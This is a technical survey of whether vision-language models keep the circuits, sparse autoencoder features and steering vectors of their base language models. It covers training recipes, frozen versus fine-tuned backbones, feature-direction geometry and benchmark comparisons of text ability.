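# Whether a vision-language model keeps its base language model's circuits, sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors

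## How a vision-language model is built from a language model, and what could carry over

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers built most open VLMs by attaching an image encoder to a finished text-only language model and training the combination further on images paired with text. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) calls this order late fusion, as opposed to early fusion, where training mixes images and text from the first step. The base language model is the parent of a late-fusion VLM, and the part of the VLM that comes from the parent is the backbone. The backbone's weights may or may not still equal the parent's.

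Interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally, has mostly dealt with text-only language models. It has identified which components carry out particular tasks and produced tools for reading and altering a model's internal state. If these findings and tools carry over to the VLM, researchers don't have to redo the work each time a language model gains an image encoder. Whether they carry over depends partly on how the image encoder and language model are combined.

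### From an image and a question to an answer

The LLaVA models have a simple design that many later models share. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which has three parts. The image encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The backbone is the language model Vicuna, a chat-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. The projector, a small two-layer network, converts the encoder's output into vectors that the backbone can take as input.

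Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a cat on a sofa and asks what the cat is lying on. The software resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels, and the encoder divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels across. The encoder outputs one vector per patch, 576 in all. The projector then maps each of these to a list of 4,096 numbers, which, as *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) sets out, is the width of a word vector in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. In the first LLaVA the projector was a single matrix W, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, wrote the step as

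H_v = W · Z_v

where Z_v holds the encoder's patch vectors and H_v the vectors that go on to the language model.

A tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the backbone looks up a 4,096-number embedding for each. The model then joins the image vectors and text embeddings end to end, so the backbone receives both in a single sequence. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) writes this input as X = [E_A; E_T], with N image vectors followed by M text vectors. Positions that come from the projector are image tokens, and positions that come from written text are text tokens.

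From here on, the VLM works like any language model. The sequence passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

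Later models vary the details. InternVL3.5 merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors, leaving 256 image tokens for a single view, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three-part layout with a larger change, a mechanism called DeepStack that injects image features into several of the language model's layers as well as its input. IBM's Granite models do something similar, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026).

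Multimodal training can be short. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 image-text pairs and then 665,000 instruction examples, which took about 26 hours on eight GPUs, and the language model's weights changed only in the later stage. This is very little compared with the training of a language model, so it is plausible that much of the base model is preserved. The training objective gives less reason to expect this, because it scores only the text of the model's answers. A projected image vector can therefore lead to the right answer without resembling the embedding of any word.

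### The residual stream

Most of the tools this report covers act on the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel between layers. Each token position has a vector that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all earlier layers' outputs at that position.

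This gives three cases for inheritance. On a text-only prompt, the projector is not used, so the VLM can differ from its parent only if its backbone weights have changed. Text tokens that follow an image still begin as word embeddings, but attention heads add information from the image positions to them as they pass through the layers. Image tokens begin as projector outputs, which the parent never received. A tool could therefore work perfectly on text-only prompts and fail on image tokens, even if no backbone weights had changed.

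In a LLaVA-style model, each token attends only to earlier ones, so image tokens placed before the question receive no information from it. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that PaliGemma 2, a Google VLM, instead lets the image and the question attend to each other. Its image tokens can therefore carry information from the text.

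### Sparse autoencoders

A single coordinate of the residual stream seldom has a clear meaning. Researchers suspect that models store far more concepts than they have coordinates, each as a direction in the space, with only a few in use at any moment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two equations. For an activation vector x from the language model,

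f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, turns x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers f(x), nearly all of them zero. The decoder, in the lower line, tries to rebuild x from that list. Each entry of f(x) belongs to one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

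L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead of their number, and TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, distinguish two ways of interpreting a sparse autoencoder's features. The encoder view is based on which inputs activate a feature and how strongly, while the decoder view is based on the features' directions and their geometry. Feature labels, such as "Chinese text" or "spatial relations", usually rest on the encoder view. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a short description. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call the learned directions "latents", because they are not guaranteed to match the concepts the model uses.

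The common measure of fit is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the average. SAEs have an FVU well above zero even on the model they were trained on. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text and found an FVU of 0.23 with about 38 active features per token, and 0.19 with about 76. An FVU measured on a VLM therefore means little without the parent model's FVU for comparison. FVU also doesn't show whether the unexplained part matters to the model's output. For that reason, Lieberum and colleagues mainly measure how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

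### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction v that someone adds to the model's activations while it runs, in order to change what it does:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some layer and position, and α sets the steering strength. A negative α moves h in the opposite direction. Steering does not change the model's weights.

One way to find v is to take the decoder direction of an SAE feature. In an example from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen team ranked the features by activation, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it during generation, which removed the stray Chinese. A simpler method, the mean shift, needs no SAE. Gan and colleagues collect sentences that each contain a word expressing some concept, such as a spatial relation. They average the activations on the concept words and subtract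 the average on the other words in those sentences. They also train linear classifiers to separate the two groups of activations and steer along the direction that separates them best.

None of these recipes covers where in a VLM's input to add the vector v. As with a text model, the user chooses a layer and a strength, but the user must also choose whether to add v at text tokens, image tokens or both.

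### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to carry out a particular task. The main way to find one is activation patching, in which the experimenter copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and checks how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation, such as the output of one MLP, replaced by the saved version. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers, positions and components maps where the information travels. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark,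 the map leaves out what both runs share, such as the processing of English grammar.

Copying activations from a run where the model succeeds into one where it fails shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the pair. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output alone has no effect, because the neuron also requires "Peace" as input. A researcher who only restored activations would therefore miss the head, even though corrupting either component breaks the completion.

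Heimersheim and Nanda also state explicitly that patching results apply only to the kind of prompt that produced them. If researchers found a circuit with text prompts, they need a separate experiment to test whether the model uses the same components to answer the same question about a picture.

### What it would cost to start again

Steering vectors take little compute, so a researcher who doubts an old one can compute a new one. SAEs take far more. The main release of Gemma Scope contains more than 400 of them, with over 30 million features. Training them took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. The features also need labels. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that relabelling would take about half a million language-model requests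 for Gemma-2-2B alone, or roughly one per feature for a 16,000-feature SAE at each of the model's 26 layers.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, matched three public suites to VLMs built on the same language models.

| SAE suite | Language models | Size of release | Matching VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, some layers of 27B) | over 400 SAEs | PaliGemma 2 |
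| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 SAEs | LLaVA-MORE |
| Qwen-Scope | three Qwen3 and four Qwen3.5 models | 14 groups of SAEs | InternVL3.5-2B |

The Qwen3.5 entries do not really belong in a comparison of parent and descendant. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on text, images and video, so those models have no text-only parent. The suites in the other entries mostly cover language models before chat tuning, whereas a VLM may start from a chat-tuned model, as LLaVA did with Vicuna. When an SAE trained on the earlier model fits such a VLM badly, chat tuning may contribute as much to the poor fit as image training.

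A warm start is an alternative to reusing the text model's SAE unchanged or training a new one from scratch. Batra and colleagues take the text model's SAE and continue training it on the VLM's activations. This saves most of the compute needed to train from scratch, but features can shift during training, so their old labels then need checking.

### Three meanings of "keeps"

A VLM can keep something from its base language model in three senses. The component can still exist, with an attention head doing the same job or a concept having its own direction. A tool built for the base model can still describe the VLM accurately, so that an SAE reconstructs its activations about as well as before and the features still fire on what their labels name. Or an intervention can still have the same effect, so that the same vector at the same strength changes the output in the same way.

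A vision-language model could keep its parent's circuits even if the parent's SAEs and steering vectors no longer work on it. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this fact to compress language models, after folding the scaling factors of the normalisation steps into neighbouring weights. Every head in the rotated model does what it did before, but an SAE from the original would read the wrong coordinates and an old steering vector would push in an unrelated direction, unless someone applied the same rotation to them. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a clean rotation, since it moves existing weights by small steps, but a failed transfer still does not prove that the parent's mechanism has gone.

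Even within a single text model, a feature that accurately tracks the input may not be useful for steering the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined a feature in Gemma 2 that fires reliably on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model keep repeating "school". Across the features they sampled from two Gemma 2 models, those that tracked the input well rarely had a clear effect on the output. If such a feature fails to steer a VLM, no steering ability has been lost, because the feature did not steer the base model either.

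## What follows from the choice of which weights to train

Some questions about inheritance can be answered without an experiment. Knowing which weights the developers trained and which they froze is enough to tell whether the VLM still contains its parent's text computation unchanged or only started from it.

### A frozen backbone and a prompt without images

Suppose the developers train only the projector and keep the language model frozen. Write h_ℓ for the residual-stream vectors after layer ℓ, one for each token of a text-only prompt. In the parent and the VLM alike,

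h_0 = the embeddings of the prompt's tokens

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where F_ℓ stands for everything that the attention heads and MLP of layer ℓ compute. The two models share an embedding table, so h_0 is the same in both. They share the weights of layer 1, so F_1 is the same function, and the same function applied to the same input gives the same h_1. The step repeats up to the last layer, and the image encoder and projector never run. Every activation in the VLM therefore equals the parent's, and every finding about the parent on text prompts holds for the VLM with no further test. That includes the flaws: an SAE with an FVU of 0.19 on some passage in the parent has an FVU of 0.19 on that passage in the VLM.

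Freezing the language model's weights doesn't guarantee that its computation stays exactly the same, because the computation also depends on things outside the weights. Google changed several of these in PaliGemma, the predecessor to PaliGemma 2. It also trained PaliGemma's language model, Gemma, but the other changes would have altered the computation even if Gemma's weights had been frozen.

One difference from Gemma is the attention mask, the rule for which positions each token may attend to. Gemma's mask is causal, so no token attends to later ones. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) used the same mask as PaliGemma 2, in which tokens before the answer attend to each other in both directions and only the answer is causal. The first word of a text-only prompt therefore receives information from the last, which never happens in Gemma. PaliGemma also adds 1,024 tokens to the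 vocabulary for positions in an image and 128 for object outlines. An ordinary English prompt contains none of them, so they don't change the internal activations, but the output probabilities now cover 1,152 more options.

Fine-tuning PaliGemma 2 for particular tasks also changes the model's computation in a way that doesn't involve its weights. Gemma 2, its base language model, applies soft-capping, a function that squashes large values, to its attention scores and output scores. Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma 2*, kept soft-capping during the main training but removed it for this fine-tuning because soft-capping made some results worse.

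The two models must also receive the same prompt. If the VLM's software wraps a question in a chat template, a circuit found on the bare question was found on a different input. Numerical precision matters less. If one model runs in 16-bit arithmetic and the other in 32-bit, their activations differ by rounding error, which is usually harmless but can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

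Even when the language model is frozen, it is easy to overlook whether the SAEs were trained on the same version of it. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) froze Gemma-2-2b-it, the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2, and trained only a linear projector. They then applied Gemma Scope SAEs and described them as perfectly aligned with the unchanged language model, but those SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2b, the version before chat tuning. Freezing guarantees that the VLM matches Gemma-2-2b-it on text, but it doesn't affect how well the SAEs fit Gemma-2-2b-it. Venhoff and colleagues also ran the same SAEs on text-only inputs as a baseline, so their comparison of images with text allows for some of this mismatch.

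### Where the guarantee stops

A text prompt can only give the first layer vectors from the embedding table, which is a finite list, whereas a projector can output any vector in the space. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) argue in *CogVLM* that image features have no direct equivalent among text inputs, and that as these features pass through the model, they drift away from what the deeper layers normally receive. A frozen backbone still applies its old function to image tokens, but the earlier findings describe how that function behaves on text and may or may not extend to image tokens. In Venhoff and colleagues' model, for example, the SAEs fitted image tokens poorly until the middle-to-late layers.

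Text tokens that come after an image start from ordinary embeddings, but attention soon changes them. Take one attention head at one text position in the first layer, and let m be the share of its attention that falls on image tokens. Setting aside the shift in token positions, the head's output is

o = (1 − m)·o_text + m·o_image

where o_text is exactly what the head would have output without the image, and o_image is a weighted average over the image tokens. The softmax function that sets attention weights never gives a weight of exactly zero, so m is always positive and even a blank photograph alters the result. How much depends on m and on how different o_image is from o_text. From the second layer on, the text tokens' own vectors already differ from the parent's, and this simple split no longer holds.

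Text that comes before the image is a minor exception. In a causal model, later positions don't affect earlier ones, so if the language model's weights are frozen, a system prompt before the image produces exactly the same activations as in the base model.

Combining the three kinds of token with the two states of the weights gives six cases.

| | Backbone weights frozen | Backbone weights changed |
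|---|---|---|
| **Text-only prompt** | Same inputs, same function. Text findings hold exactly, under the conditions above. | Same inputs, altered function. Transfer depends on how far training moved the relevant weights. |
| **Text tokens after an image** | Same function and same starting embeddings, but attention adds image information. | Altered function, and attention adds image information. |
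| **Image tokens** | Same function, inputs the parent never received. | Altered function, inputs the parent never received. |

Only the top-left case can be settled by argument. In the right-hand column, a tool may fail to transfer to image tokens because the weights changed or because the inputs did, and a single test cannot separate these causes. To tell them apart, an experimenter can test the same tool on text-only prompts, where only the weights differ, or on a VLM with a frozen backbone, where only the inputs differ.

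### Designs between the extremes

Many VLMs are neither fully frozen nor fully retrained. For each design, it matters whether someone can still run the parent's text computation exactly and whether the VLM does so by default.

**Training only the connection.** When the language model is frozen and only the projector is trained, the model processes every text-only prompt as its parent does. Venhoff and colleagues' model was trained this way, as was VisualGLM, an early Chinese-English model. According to *CogVLM2* (2024), VisualGLM's only trainable part was a Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses the image encoder's output for the language model.

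Training only the projector is the best case for reusing text tools, but the model performs worse. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments with PaliGemma, pretraining runs that updated the whole model averaged 77.2 and runs that updated only the linear projector averaged 70.7, even though both were then fine-tuned in full on each task. Venhoff and colleagues' projector-only model scored 39.6 on GQA, a test of questions about scenes, against 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. That gap is harder to interpret because LLaVA-1.5-7B also has a much larger language model.

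Developers can also train only some of the language model's layers, which *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) calls localized fine-tuning. On a text-only prompt, the layers before the first trained one still produce the same activations as in the parent model. If training changes only layer 10 and above, for example, an SAE for layer 6 fits exactly as before, while one for layer 20 might not. If training changes only the first nine layers, the later layers keep their weights but receive altered inputs, so their activations aren't guaranteed to match the parent's either.

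**Adding cross-attention layers.** Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, kept DeepMind's Chinchilla language models frozen and inserted new blocks between their layers. In each block, text tokens attend to a set of 64 vectors that summarise the image, and a new MLP then processes the result:

h ← h + tanh(α)·CrossAttention(h, image)

h ← h + tanh(β)·MLP(h)

The gates α and β are single numbers that training adjusts. Both start at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so the blocks initially add nothing and the output equals the parent's. Once training has moved the gates, the outputs no longer match. The new MLP needs no image as input, so if the software runs it on a text-only prompt, it changes h even though all the original weights are intact. Skipping the inserted blocks, or setting both gates back to zero, restores the parent exactly. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the design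 as adding visual information without disturbing the language model. This is true of the weights, but it is true of the activations only when the blocks are off.

Flamingo puts no image tokens in the language model's sequence, so the bottom row of the table is empty, and a text SAE or steering vector can only act at text tokens.

*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used the same architecture for Llama 3-V, released as Llama 3.2 Vision. The same reasoning applies if the original Llama matrices are unchanged, which anyone can check by comparing the published weights of the two models.

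**Adding separate weights for image tokens.** CogVLM takes the opposite route. Image tokens do join the sequence, but in every layer they pass through their own copies of the attention matrices and the MLP. The copies start out equal to the language model's and then train, while text tokens keep using the frozen originals. The keys, for instance, are

K = [X_I · W_I ; X_T · W_T]

where X_I and X_T are the vectors at image and text positions, W_I is the trained copy and W_T the original. A text-only prompt has no image positions, so W_I never comes into play and the parent's computation runs by default. Wang, Lv and colleagues make this claim themselves, and the layer-by-layer argument bears it out. With an image present, CogVLM straddles the two columns of the table. Its text tokens go through frozen weights and its image tokens through changed ones, and the text tokens attend to keys and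 values that the changed weights produced.

**Adding low-rank adapters.** LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning cheaply, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices with a small inner dimension r, and only they receive updates. Unlike CogVLM's extra weights, the adapter acts at every position, so it alters text-only prompts too. Removing BA brings back the parent exactly, but it also removes whatever the adapter learned about images. If the developers merge the adapter into W and publish only the sum, recovering W means going back to the parent's own checkpoint.

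A rank-r update can shift a matrix's output only within r directions, but the shift can be any size and later layers can spread it, so text tools may still fail. The limit on directions does not apply to Idefics3, a VLM from Hugging Face, because it uses DoRA, a LoRA variant that also rescales the matrix's columns and can therefore produce a full-rank change.

**Unfreezing in stages.** Many recipes freeze the language model at first, so that an untrained projector doesn't send damaging gradients into it, and train it later. The finished model then has a changed backbone, even though the backbone was frozen in the first stage. The intermediate checkpoint can still be useful to a researcher. After its first stage, LLaVA-1.5 is a projector-only VLM, and Liu and colleagues show it already answering a question about the colour of a shirt. Comparing this checkpoint with the final one on the same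 images would separate the effect of new inputs from that of changed weights, but only if the projector were held constant, because it also changes in the second stage.

Full fine-tuning updates all of the parent's weights, so the VLM contains no unmodified copy of the parent. Measuring how closely the VLM's text computation still matches the parent's requires comparing the VLM with the parent's original checkpoint.

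The trade-off between freezing and quality has also shaped which architectures developers use. Laurençon and colleagues report an earlier comparison between cross-attention and the LLaVA-style design, which puts image tokens in the sequence, using the same language model and image encoder for both. Cross-attention did much better when both pretrained parts were frozen, but worse when LoRA adapters made them trainable, despite having more parameters. Laurençon and colleagues also list twelve recent models that put image tokens in the sequence, including LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL. Most developers therefore don't use the designs that give the firmest guarantees for tools built on the base language model.

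### What the developers of open models trained

The table lists the training recipes of models that appear often in interpretability work, as their developers describe them. *LLaVA-MORE* (Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues, 2025) copies the LLaVA-1.5 procedure but uses newer language models. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extensive training of these models.

| Model | Parent language model | Treatment of the language model | Amount of multimodal training |
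|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna, 7B or 13B | Frozen, then fully trained | 558,000 examples, then 665,000 |
| LLaVA-MORE | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2, Phi-4-Mini and others | Frozen, then fully trained | 558,000 examples, then instruction data |
| Idefics3 | Llama 3.1 instruct, 8B | Frozen, then low-rank adapters | 1,000 steps frozen, then 9,500 with adapters |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma 2 before chat tuning, 2B, 9B or 27B | Fully trained from the first step | 1 billion examples, then up to 60 million at higher resolution |
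| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3 or GPT-OSS | Fully trained from the first step | About 250 billion tokens, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3.5 | None | Trained on text, images and video together | Not a separate phase |

None of the VLMs built from an existing language model kept that model's weights frozen throughout training. The exactness argument therefore does not apply to the finished models, and any claim that a text tool still works on them has to be tested by experiment.

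The entries also differ in how much the language model was trained. PaliGemma 2's language model was updated on about 1,500 times as many examples as LLaVA-1.5's. InternVL3.5 was trained on roughly one part text-only data to 2.5 parts multimodal data, with about 70 billion tokens of plain text. Text-only data rewards keeping the model's text skills, but it doesn't keep the weights from changing, because the training loss measures only outputs and different weights can produce the same outputs.

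A short training run with a low learning rate doesn't guarantee a small change to the model. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* lists LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning settings as one pass through the data in batches of 128, or about 5,200 updates, with a learning rate that peaks at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and decays to zero. The optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per update, so a weight that always moved in the same direction would travel about 0.05. For comparison, a typical entry in a matrix 4,096 wide is on the order of 1/√4096, or 0.016. In practice, weights move back and forth and end up much closer to where they began, but these settings alone don't rule out a large change. Measuring the change requires comparing the weights or activations before and after training.

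Qwen3.5 has no text-only parent, and neither do other models trained on images from the start, several of which Gan and colleagues mention. One can still ask whether such a model processes a written word and a picture of the same thing in a similar way, but that question is about sharing between modalities, not inheritance.

### What a changed direction does to an SAE and a steering vector

When training does change the weights, a concept may keep its own direction in the residual stream while that direction turns. Simple geometry gives the consequences. Let u be the feature's old direction and v its new one, both of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Then

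v = c·u + √(1 − c²)·w

where w is some direction at right angles to u. When the feature is active with strength a, the VLM's residual stream contains a·v. The old direction u picks up only the part a·c·u, which accounts for c² of the feature's variance. The remaining 1 − c² lies along w, where the old feature cannot represent it.

At c = 0.88, an angle of about 28 degrees, c² is 0.77, so the old direction misses about 23% of the feature's variance. When steering, a push of length 1 along u has a component of 0.88 along v, the direction the VLM now uses, and a component of √(1 − c²), or about 0.47, at right angles to v.

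| Cosine c | Angle | Variance the old direction misses | Push on target | Push off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.88 | 28° | 23% | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 0.70 | 46° | 51% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 75% | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Batra and colleagues use this cosine to find features that multimodal training altered. They compare each feature's decoder direction in the text model's SAE with its direction after the SAE is trained further on the VLM. The directions rotate more in the early layers when this further training includes image tokens. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is overwhelming evidence that a feature's old and new directions are related. It is still too low to make the old direction a good substitute for the new one.

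The 23% is a share of one feature's variance, so it doesn't translate directly into the SAE's overall FVU. Other features in the dictionary may cover part of w, which would improve the reconstruction but make the labels less accurate, since those features would now fire for a concept they aren't named after. A feature can also stop firing, because SAE features usually fire only above some threshold. If the SAE reads the feature along u with a threshold of 1.0, an activation of strength 1.1 exceeded the threshold before the turn but reads as 0.97 after it, so the feature stays off. Weak activations disappear first, so someone who looked only at a feature's strongest examples would not notice.

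Dividing the steering strength by 0.88 restores the full push along the target direction, but it also increases the off-target part from 0.47 to 0.54. Whether the off-target part does harm depends on what the model uses that direction for, which the cosine doesn't measure. If that direction has no effect on later layers, the old vector works as well as a new one would, at a slightly higher strength. If it overlaps with a direction for refusing requests or switching language, the old vector has a side effect that it didn't have in the parent.

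## Comparing the text behaviour and weights of a language model and its multimodal descendant

The simplest way to compare a VLM with a text-only model is to give both the same text tests. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, took the language model out of each of six released VLMs, ran it as a text model, and compared its scores with those of a text-only model from the same family. Their tests include MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), IFEval (541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python programs). The table gives the VLM's gain or loss in points.

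| VLM | Compared with | MMLU | BoolQ | IFEval | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | +1.6 | +6.0 | −5.4 | −2.1 | +7.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | +3.0 | +7.6 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −2.1 | −1.2 | −9.6 | −14.3 | +14.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +3.0 | +4.5 | −8.9 | −12.5 | +21.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | −2.3 | +0.1 | −7.9 | −11.9 | −4.4 |
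| Molmo2-O-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0 | −1.5 | −18.7 | −42.7 | not tested |

No VLM lost more than 2.3 points on MMLU or BoolQ, and several gained. All six lost points on IFEval and GSM8K, while programming scores rose for some and fell for others.

The text model in such a comparison is not always the parent. *InternVL3* (2025) reports that InternVL3 was built from the version of Qwen2.5 without chat tuning, so its row compares two descendants of that model. Its developers report better text scores than the Qwen2.5 chat models and attribute them to a training mix that was about 25% pure text. Wang and colleagues report that the smallest InternVL3.5 model beat Qwen3-0.6B on 15 of 16 text tests. The tests mostly cover knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics, so these gains are compatible with a loss on IFEval.

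The scoring method also affects the comparison. LLaVA-1.5 was built directly from Vicuna, yet two groups found opposite changes in accuracy on exam questions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, gave both models identical prompts from MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, and read each answer from the probabilities of the options. Accuracy was 53.9% for Vicuna and 39.8% for LLaVA, which was also far more overconfident. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*, had the models generate their choice, and MMLU accuracy rose from 45.5% for Vicuna to 48.9% for LLaVA. Only the first result includes ARC, which makes the tests slightly different, but prompts and scoring probably explain most of the disagreement.

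Zhu and colleagues did find the same weakness as Choi and colleagues. IFEval scores fell in all six multimodal models they tested, one of which handles audio instead of images. Larger models didn't consistently lose less. Qwen2-VL lost 10.2 points on a mathematics test at 7 billion parameters and 5.3 at 72 billion, but its IFEval loss grew from 9.6 points to 18.5.

Further training of any kind, with or without images, might cause some of these losses. To test this, Choi and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on image-text data and one on text, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the IFEval score had fallen from 59.9 to 43.6 with image-text data and to 55.8 with text. The two datasets also differ in writing style, so images may not be the only cause of the larger drop.

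Images don't seem to harm text ability when they are present from the start of training. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) held the text budget at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text tests stayed about the same, and text-only spatial reasoning improved. *More Than Seeing* (2026) also reports closely matched text averages with and without images. Like Qwen3.5, though, these models have no text-only parent.

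### Text-only data, freezing and adapters

Adding text to the training mix helps, but the amount varies widely. In *GenieBlue* (2025), Lu, Chen and colleagues trained a VLM from BlueLM-3B, a language model for phones. The model's average over seven text tests fell from 60.2 to 43.8 after fine-tuning on 7 million examples, about 1.5 million of which were text-only. Adding another 2 million text examples raised the average to 47.0. The score on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, recovered from 19.3 to 30.6, against 38.9 originally. The score on MT-Bench, which grades conversation, did not recover. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports a similar partial recovery in Basque, with text making up 17% of the data.

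*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a better result than the BlueLM study. Its developers fine-tuned one version on 3.48 million text conversations and another on the same conversations plus about 3.9 million multimodal ones, and the second version kept its text performance. The contrast is probably due more to the baselines. BlueLM-3B had already had its own chat tuning, which the added public data could not reproduce, whereas both versions of Apertus were trained on the same text. The share of text doesn't explain the contrast, since text made up about 39% of the examples in Lu and colleagues' larger mix and 47% in the Apertus mix.

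Keeping the original weights for text prompts avoids any loss of text performance. GenieBlue does this by using the original language model when there is no image, and its text scores are identical to BlueLM's. But this approach gives worse image performance than full fine-tuning. In Lu and colleagues' tests on BlueLM, low-rank adapters kept 91.8% of the image performance of full fine-tuning, and trained copies of a quarter of the layers, spaced evenly through the model, kept 96.6%. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal also combines a frozen language model with adapters, and according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), its performance on pure text is unchanged.

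Adapters preserve a model's text ability only if they don't act on text tokens. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) compared two ways of adapting a LLaMA model. Adapters that acted on both text and image tokens reduced average text performance by 15.35%, while a variant designed to leave text processing unchanged reduced it by 0.14%. Idefics3, whose adapters act on all tokens, lost 22.7 points on IFEval, the most of the 17 VLMs that Choi and colleagues compared.

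### Taxonomic knowledge in seven model pairs

A broad benchmark can't show whether a model has lost knowledge or become worse at using it. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) separated the two for knowledge of which things belong to which categories. The study paired seven VLMs with their reported parents: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral, Molmo and LLaVA-OneVision with versions of Qwen2, Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5, and two versions of Llama 3.2 Vision with Llama 3.1.

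The main test, TaxonomiGQA, contains no images. A program turns a photograph's annotations into a written description, which might mention a dog on a surfboard. The model then answers a yes-or-no question that replaces the object with a broader category, such as whether the scene contains any mammals. It gets credit only if it also correctly answers four control questions about categories that don't include dogs.

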